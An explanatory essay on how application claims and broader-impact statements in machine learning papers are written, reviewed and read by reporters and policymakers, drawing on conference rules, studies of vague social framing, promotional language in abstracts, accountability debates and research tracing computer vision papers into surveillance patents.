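# How application claims in machine learning papers are read by policymakers and the public

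## What is an application claim, and what must authors say about impact?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences, in papers of eight or nine pages. Many of these papers include a sentence or two of application claims, which are statements about what the work is or could be useful for outside research. One such claim might be that a new image model could help radiologists, or that a faster planning algorithm could cut a delivery firm's fuel bill.

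Authors write application claims mainly for other researchers, who have read many of them and know how much to discount them. Reporters, campaigners and government staff may not. Since 2020, some large conferences have also required authors to address the harm their work could do, which gives outsiders a second kind of text to quote. The conferences publish their rules, so it is easy to find out what they require, but much harder to find out how readers interpret what authors write.

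### The parts of a paper, and how it reaches the public

The best-known machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their papers open with an abstract, one paragraph on the problem, the method and the main result. The authors then explain in the introduction why the problem matters. The abstract and introduction usually contain the motivational framing, meaning the case for caring about the work, and application claims tend to appear there.

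In the middle of the paper, the authors describe their method and report experiments, often on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset and score for comparing methods. Then they discuss limitations. ICML authors also write an impact statement on the work's possible good and bad effects on society and put it just before the references. NeurIPS authors fill in a paper checklist, which includes a question about effects on society, and attach it at the end, after any appendices. A reader who stops after the introduction will often have read about the benefits but not the harms.

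Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers judge it in a process called peer review. The review is double-blind, meaning reviewers do not know who wrote the paper and authors do not know who reviewed it. ICML aims for three reviews of each paper. After the authors reply and the reviewers discuss the paper, an area chair, who oversees a batch of submissions, recommends a decision. ICLR posts anonymous submissions on a public website during review, while ICML keeps submissions private until it accepts them. From 2026, ICML also publishes the original submission and the reviews alongside the final version, so readers can check whether reviewers made the authors tone down a claim.

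The public can read the paper well before that. Authors may post it as a preprint, a version put online before or without peer review, often on the free server arXiv. The NeurIPS template has a preprint setting that prints "Preprint. Work in progress." in the footer, and authors who use it may not name the conference they submitted to. ICML likewise forbids authors to advertise a paper as an ICML submission during review. Both rules protect blind review, but they also mean that a reporter cannot tell from the preprint whether the paper is under review, was rejected or was never submitted. For ICML 2026, more than five months passed between the submission deadline and the conference.

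### Hopes, present claims and forecasts

Sentences about a method's use can be hopes, present claims or forecasts, and each kind needs different evidence. A hope names a purpose the work might serve. A present claim describes what the method does now. A forecast predicts what will happen to people or institutions if the method spreads. Another researcher can check a present claim by rerunning the experiment. A hope is almost impossible to refute, because a method that has failed many times still "could help". Whether a forecast comes true depends on who adopts the method, what it replaces and what the law allows, none of which can be determined from a benchmark score.

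An abstract can put a present claim and a hope close together. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models can build their own software tools from a plain description of a task. It reports that even strong models struggle to do this in one attempt. The best model in the main results scored 0.372 for success in a single pass, and 0.604 when it could run and repair its code (1 would match the tools the researchers supplied for comparison). These are present claims that anyone with the data can test. The abstract ends with the hope that the benchmark will steer research toward tools "capable of addressing broader real-world challenges". No experiment in the paper bears on that hope, and none needs to, as long as readers don't mistake it for a result.

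Suppose a paper presents a new method for deciding whether two photographs show the same face, and its introduction calls the method "useful for finding missing persons". Because "useful" describes the method as it is now, the phrase can be read as a claim that the method already helps find missing persons, though everyone in the field will read it as a hope.

Suppose the experiments use a benchmark of celebrity photographs. The method recognises 98 of every 100 true pairs and wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in 10,000. These results are good and may be correct. The authors have not lied, but they tested whether two pictures match and wrote about searching a database, which is a different task. If one photograph of a missing teenager is compared with two million faces, the same error rate yields about 200 false matches (2,000,000 divided by 10,000), along with the right one if the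 teenager is in the database. The family's photograph may also be six years old and less well lit than celebrity photographs mostly are.

Near the end they forecast that wider use of face matching may shorten searches but may also make covert surveillance cheaper. Three readers now pick up the paper. Both the readers and the paper are fictional, so the example shows how the text can be read, but not how often people read it that way.

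The reviewer barely notices the claim about missing persons, because specialists read such phrases as a routine introduction, and checks the tables to see whether the score of 98 beats the previous best. A careful reviewer might ask the authors to write "could one day help", to test on old photographs, or to explain whether the people in the dataset agreed to be included.

A reporter with an hour to cover the preprint writes the headline "New AI finds missing people," which presents a hoped-for use as something the system already does. Another reporter who starts from the end of the same paper could write that its creators warn of cheap surveillance. That would be accurate, but it would make one sentence written out of duty sound like an alarm.

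The legislative aide is preparing a memo on a bill to restrict police use of face recognition, and could argue for an exemption by citing the paper's sympathetic use and the number attached to it. The European Union's AI Act has such an exemption. It bans most live biometric identification by police in public places but makes an exception for missing-person searches. An aide on the other side of the bill could quote the surveillance sentence. Both memos would cite the paper correctly, but neither citation would show that the method finds anyone.

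### How the impact rules came about

The demand that authors write about harm goes back to a 2018 proposal from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. In *It's Time to Do Something*, the proposal's 2021 preprint, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues argued that computer scientists view their work through "rose-colored glasses". They said that papers, grant applications and press releases list the benefits and leave out the harms, and compared this to medical researchers reporting a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects. They gave examples but no count, so the charge is best read as the testimony of twelve insiders.

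As a remedy, Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers act as gatekeepers and insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". They wanted authors to support each impact with citations, and complained that reviewers too often accepted vague claims, even about positive impacts. As a lenient first threshold for "reasonable", they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that has received significant press coverage. They thought a paper likely to do more harm than good could still be published, but that the profession should hold it against people who keep choosing such projects. They were stricter about grant proposals because taxpayers fund them.

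Hecht and colleagues rejected the objection that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology. They argued that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, so they can hardly plead uncertainty when asked about harms. This is a good reply to the idea that harms are uniquely unpredictable, but it doesn't show that researchers can predict benefits or harms well. The group also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, which it discouraged but considered better than the existing silence.

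Hecht and colleagues also advised journalists to ask about downsides, and to call other researchers if the first one can think only of upsides. They thought this mattered most for preprints, where no reviewer has vetted the claims about impact, and some of them thought the press should not cover preprints at all.

Two years later, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2020 required every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss both good and bad outcomes. The stated purpose was "to provide a balanced perspective". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes a fuller explanation from the organisers, who wanted researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the beneficial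 products. The organisers told reviewers to check that authors had addressed the matter adequately, but a poor statement alone could not get a paper rejected, and authors of very theoretical work could write that the discussion did not apply to them.

In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, the AI researcher Deborah Raji defended the rule against people who would leave questions of societal impact to ethics specialists, calling their attitude "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Prunkl and colleagues were more guarded. They hoped the statements would warn policymakers of problems earlier and show where researchers agreed about risks, which would make outsiders part of the intended audience from the start. But they also feared that statements understating the risks would give readers a false sense of security.

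The stand-alone statement was required for one year. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), who studied the 2020 statements, call the requirement an experiment. In 2021 the programme chairs replaced it with a checklist because authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. The checklist covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics as well as social effects, where it narrowed the request to negative impacts.

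From 2021, authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it had to fit within the page limit. The impact section had not counted toward the limit in 2020, but now it took up space that could have gone to results. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to social effects when using the extra page, but authors could easily use it to report another experiment instead.

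ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the one NeurIPS used in 2021. ICML instead followed the older model and required an impact statement.

### What authors must write in 2026

NeurIPS requires the checklist, and the organisers reject papers that omit it without reading them. Authors answer each question yes, no or N/A and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. The final answers are published with the paper, although publishing them was optional in 2021.

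The question on broader impacts is whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts" of the work. This wording restores positive impacts to the question. As recently as 2023, according to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, the question covered only negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper. Authors who now answer "no" or "N/A" must explain why. They still don't need a section titled "broader impacts", according to the NeurIPS handbook for 2026.

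NeurIPS expects authors to point out a harmful use when there is a "direct path" to it from their work, but not when the work is generic. In the organisers' example, someone who improves image generators can reasonably mention disinformation, while someone who finds a quicker way to train any neural network need not mention that it would also speed up deepfakes. Face matching has a direct path to harmful uses. Authors should also consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. For the invented paper, these could include a police force tracking a demonstration, an innocent person being stopped over a false match, and a stalker identifying someone from a photograph.

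Another question on the NeurIPS checklist bears more directly on application claims. Authors must say whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect what the paper contributes, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will take a "no" badly. Claims should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to carry over to other settings. It is still "fine to include aspirational goals as motivation", as in the missing-persons example, so long as readers can tell that "these goals are not attained by the paper". NeurIPS doesn't specify where authors must make this clear. A caveat on page eight might satisfy a reviewer who reads the whole paper, but it wouldn't help someone who reads only the abstract.

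Authors who want credit for a real application can now claim it formally. NeurIPS (2026) introduced contribution types, which authors choose at submission and cannot change afterwards. "Use-Inspired" is for papers built around the needs of a specific application, while the organisers expect most papers to be "General". A 2024 paper on estimating the height of forest canopies would qualify as Use-Inspired. Although its core models were not new, its authors analysed what makes the problem unusual and adapted their method to it. *Segment Anything*, a 2023 paper on a model that picks out objects in images, would not qualify, because it was neither motivated by nor tested against the needs of a particular use.

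NeurIPS sets tougher questions for papers labelled Use-Inspired. Reviewers should ask whether people outside the conference already had the need or whether the authors made it up to justify an interesting technical problem. Methods and measures should suit the use, and new methods should be compared with whatever people commonly use now, whether or not it is machine learning. The authors in the invented example would have to talk to people who search for missing persons, test on ageing photographs and compare their method with current practice. If they tick "General", they avoid these requirements. Reviewers then judge whether the claims are supported and whether others are likely to build on the work, but no criterion requires them to ask whether the use described in the introduction is real.

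ICML appears stricter because it requires every main-track author to include an impact statement, exempting only position papers, which argue for a view. The sentence requiring this in the 2026 call for papers repeats the 2020 NeurIPS sentence word for word, and ICML still sends authors to a guide written for NeurIPS that year. But ICML left out the line about discussing both positive and negative outcomes, and added a provision that weakens the requirement.

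ICML lets authors copy a standard two-sentence disclaimer verbatim as their whole impact statement when the social implications are the well-established ones that come with advancing the field. In it, they state that the paper "presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning" and that it could affect society in many ways, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML also encourages authors to consider whether something does deserve discussion, and reminds them that ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper.

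The 2026 call has "none of which we feel", but an older version, which Hullman quoted in February 2024, has "none which we feel", so anyone counting disclaimers by text search should try both. Hullman, a computer scientist who has studied impact statements, found the disclaimers funny. She paraphrased them as authors telling the world that their work is terribly important on so many levels and that they have unfortunately run out of space. She suggested moving the discussion into the related-work section and having authors cite existing critics, which is close to what Hecht and colleagues had wanted.

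In the *Tool-Genesis* preprint of March 2026, Xia and colleagues left ICML's instructions to authors under "Impact Statement" instead of choosing what to say. The instructions include the old disclaimer, in quotation marks, and the advice to think about whether more is needed. This is a single preprint and may since have been corrected, but it shows that template text can reach readers unedited.

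### How an ethics flag works

An ethics flag is a reviewer's mark that a submission raises an ethical concern and may need a separate ethics review. On the ordinary NeurIPS review form, reviewers either tick a box for no or very minor concerns or pick from a list of major ones, which includes data privacy and consent, discrimination, environmental impact, and human rights "including surveillance". Area chairs can flag papers too.

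The paper then goes to volunteer ethics reviewers. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to take up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period running to 13 August. They write comments that the authors can see and answer, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair weigh those comments with everything else. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, whatever its scientific merit. ICML divides these powers in the same way.

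Reviewers are meant to flag doubtful cases for ethics review. If the problem is plain, NeurIPS tells them to skip that review and raise it with the area chair. One of its examples is a paper that fails to discuss dual use, the possibility that its method could serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. The result might be a request to revise, or rejection with encouragement to try another conference. This fits poorly with the checklist's assurance that a "no" is generally harmless. Reviewers also have instructions to reward authors who are open about possible harms, so if reviewers follow them, the face-matching authors should be safer being open.

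ICML's *Research Ethics* sorts flags differently. One category is for inappropriate potential applications, so a reviewer can object to the use itself as well as to the data or the experiments. Another covers legal compliance and lists practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, including building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet. If the invented authors had collected their photographs that way, stating a good purpose in the introduction would not excuse it. But ICML accepts that authors need not deal comprehensively with the risks of speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Someone who presented the same method as a general advance in comparing images could try to rely on this allowance, so the application claim that makes a paper attractive may also be the reason it is flagged.

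In 2020, the first year of the system at NeurIPS, 13 papers reached the ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues point out that a university's ethics board examines a project before it begins, whereas a conference sees it only after it is finished. By the time a reviewer flags the face-matching paper, its authors have gathered the photographs, trained the model and quite possibly posted the preprint.

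## What do introductions say the research is for?

Many machine learning papers never mention a use outside research. When authors do name one, they often leave out who would use the method and how. Researchers found this by collecting papers and labelling their contents, which gives good evidence about what authors write but almost none about how readers interpret it.

### How often authors mention a social need

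*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts* (2021), 71 of the papers mentioned no societal need or impact, and only three contained an attempt to link the research to a societal need. The article omits a breakdown of the other 26, as well as which sections the annotators read, how they rated the links and how often they agreed. It appeared a year before the study was formally published, so the final figures may differ.

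The papers mentioned harm even less often. One discussed negative effects, another said there might be some, and the other 98 did not mention any. All 100 predate the 2020 NeurIPS requirement that papers include a statement of their broader impact.

Authors appealed mostly to performance, generalisation, efficiency, novelty, quantitative evidence and building on past work. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. In 2018 and 2019, 79% of the papers had ties to companies, about double the share a decade earlier. Birhane and colleagues concluded that researchers were putting the needs of their own community and of large firms above those of society.

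They fairly criticized the 71 papers that make no application claims. But an author who writes only about error rates also makes the public no promises. Much of the field's most cited work evidently did well without application claims, which matters for the argument over whether authors could leave them out.

Highly cited papers at two conferences may not resemble the rest of the field. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) examined a much larger sample of 101,919 AI papers posted on arXiv between 2014 and 2024. It used a classifier, trained on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences, to find societal content in abstracts, introductions and conclusions. The classifier counts any sentence about a value such as privacy or a topic such as healthcare, so it catches much more than application claims. Even so, in papers written only by computer scientists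 and engineers, it counted an average of 7.8% of sentences. Only 12% of all the papers had a main research question about society.

The share of societal content fluctuated over the decade without a clear trend, but who wrote it changed. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of the societal sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. More of the field's societal writing therefore comes from teams in which nobody studies society. These figures don't measure the quality of the sentences.

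### Uses without users

A 2017 paper by Wang introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements labeled by how truthful they are. Wang motivates the work with the 2016 American presidential election and a "growing epidemic of fake news". Wang then says that the first public dataset for the task had only 221 statements, too few for machine learning, a shortage that LIAR fixes. But Wang doesn't say who would use a classifier trained on LIAR, or what should happen to a statement the classifier marks false.

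Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, use this introduction as their first example. They took the 100 most cited papers from a running list of work on automated fact-checking. Two of the researchers labelled passages from the introductions, turning to the abstract when something important was missing. They looked for whose claims the tool would check, who would act on its output, who would own it, which machine learning technique it used, how someone would apply it, and its final goal. Then they judged whether these pieces fitted together. Their agreement on this judgement was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

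They found that 82 of the papers presented the work as a way to limit misinformation, and that 56 described its use vaguely. The most common omission, in 31 papers, was what would happen after a system identified suspect claims. A platform could delete the post, put a warning on it or send it to a journalist, and readers can't judge the benefit without knowing which. Nineteen papers presented the system as a way to fight misinformation without explaining how anyone would use it. In 14, it was unclear whether the system would replace human fact-checkers or help them. Some papers fell into more than one group.

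The clearer papers had problems too. Of those that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification, which sorts statements into categories such as true and false. Only 31% included a step for retrieving evidence, although professionals spend most of their effort finding and explaining it. Authors cited research to show that the plan could work for only 18% of the clear accounts of use, and for none of the vague ones. Some of the cited research didn't support the plan. One paper cited in support of fully automated fact-checking had merely suggested that the task might be relevant.

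Hate speech research looks similar. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) labelled 49 highly cited papers and judged about 64% of the framings in them to be vague. Only about 15% specified a practical application. A paper can have several framings, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the 56 papers in the fact-checking study. Their example of vagueness is a 2019 paper in which Ousidhoum and colleagues hoped to improve hate speech detection but never specified who would use the results.

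Under Chamoun and colleagues' scheme, a paper can have a clear framing without having a practical use. For example, an author can state that the aim is to learn how sarcasm causes a classifier to make errors, which they call scientific inquiry. The framing would be vague if the author said the same experiment was meant to "fight hate" without explaining how.

They also built a system around a language model to label 102 fact-checking papers from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 7.8% included plans for full automation, compared with 22.0% of the earlier set, while the share with plans to assist human fact-checkers rose from 18.0% to 27.5%. If these figures are right, authors have become more modest about replacing people. But some of the change may come from the switch in labelling method, since humans labelled the earlier papers and the system labelled the later ones. In tests on fact-checking papers,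 the system's labels overlapped with human labels by only about 35%.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2023) found much the same gap in research on summarising text. Their paper, *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research*, reviewed 333 papers from 2020 to 2022, and only about 22% considered existing or expected users. More than half of those aimed to save someone labour, for instance by summarising meetings or medical records. Yet researchers hardly ever tested whether a summary was useful, so they seldom found out whether it saved any work. Liu and colleagues also classed 122 of the systems as general-purpose, because the papers either described them that way or named no domain. About 52% of these systems were built or tested using only news articles, so a hospital manager reading about one would learn how well it summarises news, but not how well it summarises medical records.

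The most ambitious social aims appear in work on low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train models on. *Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) labelled 100 papers on these languages and on multilingual systems. Serving communities was a goal in 55% of them and reducing inequality in 48%. Fourteen per cent presented a technical tool as an answer to a social or political problem without evidence that it would work, and 11% made unsupported claims about decolonisation or saving languages. The 11% figure is probably too high for the subfield as a whole, because Ousidhoum and colleagues found some of the papers by searching for words such as "revival" and "decolonization".

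They also compared ten of these papers with ten on the same tasks in English or Chinese. The technical contributions were comparable, but the papers on low-resource or multilingual systems more often mentioned disaster relief, illiteracy or ethnic tensions, even when their main product was a benchmark for a single task. The English and Chinese papers mostly discussed robustness and performance. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the annotators could see which languages each paper covered. Ousidhoum also worked on the fact-checking and hate speech studies, so all three studies share a labelling scheme and probably a sense of what counts as vague.

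Some claims would be easy to test on people, but authors often don't test them. Explainable AI research develops methods meant to help people understand what a model is doing. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) identified 237 papers that claimed their methods were explainable to humans, and 46% of them included no human evaluation. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field needs firmer foundations, found that 76% of the explainability papers it surveyed demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream impact, while 11% included a user study. That survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

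### Promotional language in abstracts

Abstracts have become more promotional. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted what they call sensational language, in categories such as importance, novelty, scale and utility. The rate in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 sensational words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. It rose more slowly in arXiv papers outside machine learning.

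The gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the assistants amplify hype, but their evidence is the timing, and the rise had begun years earlier. Counting words also doesn't distinguish exaggeration from an accurate description of an important result. Most of the categories don't concern uses outside research, so authors could be praising the novelty of their methods more without promising society more than before. That would fit with Markus and colleagues, who found no clear growth in societal content over nearly the same years.

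Papers in other sciences also use promotional language. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from biomedical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which the use of 139 hype adjectives grew significantly between 1985 and 2020. Much of this language predates the machine learning boom.

### Why authors write these sentences

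Limited space partly explains why introductions can be vague about applications. Authors may have only a paragraph for the motivation, which is enough to mention misinformation or cancer but rarely enough to describe how a newsroom or a hospital works. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that some authors also put less effort into the introduction than into the results. They also guess that competing for a benchmark score is easier than involving users, that research on psychology and journalism can be daunting, and that people who have spent years on a method may find its usefulness obvious. They say a proper answer would require interviewing the authors.

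Reviewers criticize papers both for lacking a practical use and for promising too much of one. *ActReview* (2026), a paper on training models to write peer reviews, sorts reviewers' criticisms into types, one of which covers both work that seems impractical or unlikely to have real-world impact and "overclaimed practical impact". A vague sentence about possible benefits is an easy way to deal with both criticisms, since it mentions a use but contains little that anyone can check.

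Reviewers may also punish authors who take social impact more seriously. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) describes computer networking researchers who departed from the usual technical framing. Reviewers repeatedly rejected their submissions as irrelevant or trivial, and the researchers eventually compromised on how they presented societal impact. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) cites a finding that researchers may care a good deal about societal impact but adjust or play down their aims to satisfy collaborators, funders and reviewers.

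Funders and employers add to the pressure. Kou and colleagues point out that universities judge computer scientists on their impact when deciding tenure, and that researchers shape their work to fit what funders want. They cite a study that found the label "basic research" often obscured military aims in US Department of Defense grant calls. This evidence is about careers and projects, however, and doesn't show that any funder asked for a particular sentence in an introduction.

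Ousidhoum and colleagues found that authors often supported social aims by citing themselves or the same few language processing papers. For example, authors worried about endangered languages would cite earlier technical work that didn't show how a new tool would keep a language alive.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, had already shown how this happens with a technical claim. The inventors of batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks, said it worked by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. They never defined this shift precisely enough to test the explanation, and later work suggested that it may be wrong. Even so, other researchers wrote that "it is well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train. Specialists who repeat a doubtful explanation in their own subject are unlikely to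 be more careful with a sentence about newsrooms or hospitals.

In 2018, two years before NeurIPS required impact statements, Lipton and Steinhardt counted journalists and policymakers among the readers of research papers. They objected to the phrase "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer" because dermatologists have to cope with varied and changing circumstances, while the classifier had done well only on test images resembling its training data. They also feared that naming equations after terms from discrimination law would lead policymakers to think fairness was easy to build in. Several of the examples they criticized came from their own papers. They did not measure how common these habits were and said they were speculating that the habits were spreading, so the paper is best read as a record of two researchers' concerns.

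The paper on dropout, a technique for training neural networks, speculates at length about the technique's resemblance to sexual reproduction, but does so in a section labelled "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding. Anyone writing an application claim could label speculation in the same way.

### Should authors have to defend application claims?

Kou, Calacci and Lin argue that authors should defend application claims with evidence, as they already defend claims about a model's accuracy. They call application claims "social claims" and include claims about what a method can do as well as whom it will benefit. They use the term "claim-reality gap" for the difference between the benefits or functions a paper claims and what its method delivers.

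The argument starts from a mismatch between claims and evidence. Authors promise real-world benefits and support the promise with a benchmark score, which can't show that anyone is better off. The promise can still bring them money and standing, and later authors can cite it as established fact. Finding out what the technology does is left to others, including auditors, regulators, journalists and the people it affects. They have to learn the technical language to do it, while researchers have no matching duty to learn about them.

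Kou and colleagues argue that nobody can hold researchers to account for these claims. They borrow a definition of accountability in which a person has to explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. They think impact statements and checklists fall short because conferences enforce them loosely. They call the result a "dead zone of accountability", a part of the research system that resists scrutiny.

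At least one conference holds application claims to a higher standard. For over three decades, Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence has asked for deployed systems with measurable benefits. So researchers can back up such claims, at least when they have a working system to measure, which most authors at NeurIPS or ICML don't.

Kou and colleagues consider four replies, one of which is that experienced readers already discount these claims. They answer that experienced readers are not the whole audience, which is plainly true of papers that anyone can download, but they have little evidence on whether other readers discount the claims too. Their more interesting point is that if specialists discount a promised benefit, nobody examines it until somebody builds something harmful. Specialists also don't always discount unsupported statements, as the spread of internal covariate shift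 shows.

Another reply is that machine learning researchers have no training in social questions. Kou and colleagues answer that they aren't asking anyone to become a social scientist, and that there is a middle ground between "doing it all and doing nothing at all". This answer is sound because an author who can't judge whether a tool would help fact-checkers has no basis for claiming that it will.

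Their historical example is less convincing. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that used uniform groups of patients, and researchers developed a second valid way of designing trials that was closer to clinical practice. This shows that outside pressure can improve science. But the activists supplied knowledge that the researchers lacked, so the example supports consulting the people affected more than asking authors to work things out alone. Consultation takes time and money, and *Position* suggests, based on anecdotes, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies for that reason.

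Kou and colleagues' weakest argument is against simply deleting the claims. They say this is neither feasible nor productive, because the field rewards usefulness and readers will infer a benefit even if authors never mention one. Yet 71 of the 100 highly cited papers in the Birhane study mentioned no societal need. The English and Chinese papers in the comparison by Ousidhoum and colleagues also relied on technical aims for their motivation. Readers may well infer uses from a paper on face recognition whatever its authors write, but Kou and colleagues don't show that readers infer as much when authors mention no benefit as when they promise one. Deleting a claim also prevents reporters from quoting it.

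Other objections to deletion are stronger. Schlichtkrull and colleagues want authors to state intended uses so that fact-checkers can say whether they need the tool and critics can look for ways it might fail. If authors designed a method for a particular use, deleting that use would hide something readers should know. Deletion may also be harder for some authors than for others, since Ousidhoum and colleagues think reviewers may expect more justification for work on languages other than English. Deletion makes most sense when the stated use had no influence on the research. Authors with a sincere but distant hope can do what NeurIPS already asks and make clear that they haven't achieved it.

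The last reply is that nobody can trace a harm back to a sentence in a paper. Kou and colleagues concede that it is unclear how a sentence would lead to harm and leave the tracing to future work, but they call it "intellectual laziness" to treat the unknown as a reason to do nothing. This answer is good if they only want evidence for claims, because scientists routinely ask each other to support statements without first proving that an unsupported one would hurt somebody.

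It is a poor answer if they want authors to face consequences for harm, which their definition of accountability seems to involve. They cite the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, alongside papers that called the technology convenient or close to human performance. They don't show that anyone involved in the arrest relied on those papers. They would need to show that to blame the authors, but not to ask them for better evidence.

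Kou and colleagues propose that researchers collect application claims from papers, sort them into categories and record what kinds of evidence usually support each one. They also suggest diagrams that connect each claim to its evidence, partly to help policymakers and others without technical training. They don't say how much evidence a claim needs. A claim that a method works now would presumably need a test with its intended users, while a hope that it will work later might only need to name those users and cite some reason to think it could.

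Such tests don't have to be large. Schlichtkrull and colleagues praise a 2020 study by Fan and colleagues, who built a system that writes short briefings on the evidence about a claim. Crowdworkers who were given the briefings judged more accurately whether claims were true. The experiment tested whether the briefings helped the people reading them, though it couldn't show that the system would reduce misinformation in the world.

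## Do the uses that follow match the uses that papers name?

They often don't. People use methods in ways their inventors never mentioned, and many uses that authors mention never happen. Researchers have studied the first problem mainly by tracing computer vision papers into patents, and the second by reviewing medical AI. This work is better evidence about real uses than anything in a paper's introduction, but it doesn't show how readers interpret papers.

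### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Computer vision is the branch of AI that deals with images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) examines how much computer vision research contributes to surveillance. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*.

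The preprint linked papers to patents using an existing list of citations, which two other researchers had extracted by computer. A manual check showed that over 99% of the links on the list were correct, but that the list missed about 22% of the real ones, so the total number of links is probably too low.

A team of six then read 100 papers and 100 patents citing them, all from 2010 or later, line by line and including the figures. They noted the most personal kind of data each technology extracted. In 90 of the papers and 86 of the patents, this was data about people, and Nature Asia's press release (2025) gives the same figures for the published version. In 71 papers and 65 patents, the data concerned bodies or body parts, most often faces. Others extracted data about places such as homes, offices and streets. Only one paper and one patent were limited to non-human data, and the rest used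 generic words such as "images" without specifying whether people were included.

The 90% figure comes from a sample in which every paper was cited by at least one patent, so it doesn't describe computer vision as a whole. The preprint also sometimes gives 90% for papers and patents together, although its counts come to 88%.

Kalluri and colleagues could not read all 23,000 patents, so they searched them for words that had signalled surveillance in the close reading, such as "pedestrian", "prison" and "facial recognition". They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of these words. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from half of the 664 papers published in the 1990s to 79% of the 2,327 published in the 2010s.

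That is a rise from about 330 papers to about 1,840, the study's best-known finding. Most of this fivefold increase comes from 3.5-fold growth in the number of papers that patents cite for any purpose, so the count would have more than tripled even if the surveillance share had stayed at half. The increase in the share is better evidence that the field has turned toward people than the rise in the count. Paper titles changed in the same direction, with words such as "shape" and "edge" typical of the 1990s and "person" and "action" typical of the 2010s.

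Kalluri and colleagues also found that authors often call people "objects". One paper explicitly used "objects" for both things and human body parts. Another described its method as a way to classify objects and never mentioned humans in the text, but tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting".

### What the patents can and can't show

Many computer vision researchers would reply that "object" is a technical term. Object detection is the standard name for finding and labelling anything in a picture, including people. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Kalluri answered that this usage was never inevitable, and that people had made a concerted effort to establish it in patent law. Myra Cheng, another member of the team, said the word makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

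Neither answer shows that any particular author chose the word to hide something, but outsiders may still not know what it covers. A specialist knows that an object detector may detect people, while a legislative aide who searches a set of papers for "person" or "surveillance" would miss the paper with the tiny labels.

The definition's breadth is a more serious problem. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance, at its most general, as "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons". This covers both a car that brakes for pedestrians and a camera network that follows protesters. Luca Soldaini, a team member, told 404 Media that self-driving cars collect images of people without their consent and that police have requested the footage. That is a good answer for cars that keep their recordings, but it wouldn't apply to a car that detects a pedestrian, brakes and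 deletes the image.

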